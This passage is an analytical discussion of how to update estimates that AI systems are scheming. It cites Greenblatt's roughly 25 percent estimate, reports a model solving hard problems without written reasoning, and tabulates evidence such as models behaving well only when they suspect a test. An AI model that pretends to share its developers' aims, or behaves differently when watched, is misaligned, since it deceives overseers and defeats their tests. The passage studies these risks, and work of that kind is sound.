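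Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, went further in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). He put the chance at about 25 percent that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, meaning that they would pretend to share their developers' aims while working towards their own. He then estimated how much each of several properties those AIs might have would change that figure. For example, the ability to do a lot of reasoning without writing it down would raise it.

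AISI has since measured something close to this. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Anyone who had adopted Greenblatt's list should count this as bad news, and should have counted it as good news if the figure had stayed at six minutes.

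Greenblatt's list is about scheming, but a proponent of the loophole argument could make a similar one. The table shows how far each of the two versions of the claim allows such a list, and how a critic could reasonably respond.

| Observation | Strong claim | Graded claim | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs for a year without a known exploit | Unaffected, because the fatal loophole may appear later | The estimate falls for that design and level of capability | Ordinary safeguards were enough for that year |
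| A model behaves well in tests and equally well when it is less suspicious | Unaffected, because a stronger model may differ | The estimate falls, and test awareness no longer excuses the clean record | The good behaviour is probably real |
| A model behaves well only when it suspects a test | Unaffected, although proponents may cite it as support | The estimate rises, and earlier clean tests count for less | Developers need better tests and further training |
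| Safety measures keep working through several generations of models | Unaffected, because the next generation may defeat them | The estimate falls for the next generation | Lessons from weak systems carry over |
| An exploit that nobody had listed defeats a design | Confirmed for that design only | The estimate rises for similar designs | Ordinary design still works if people can recover and repair it |
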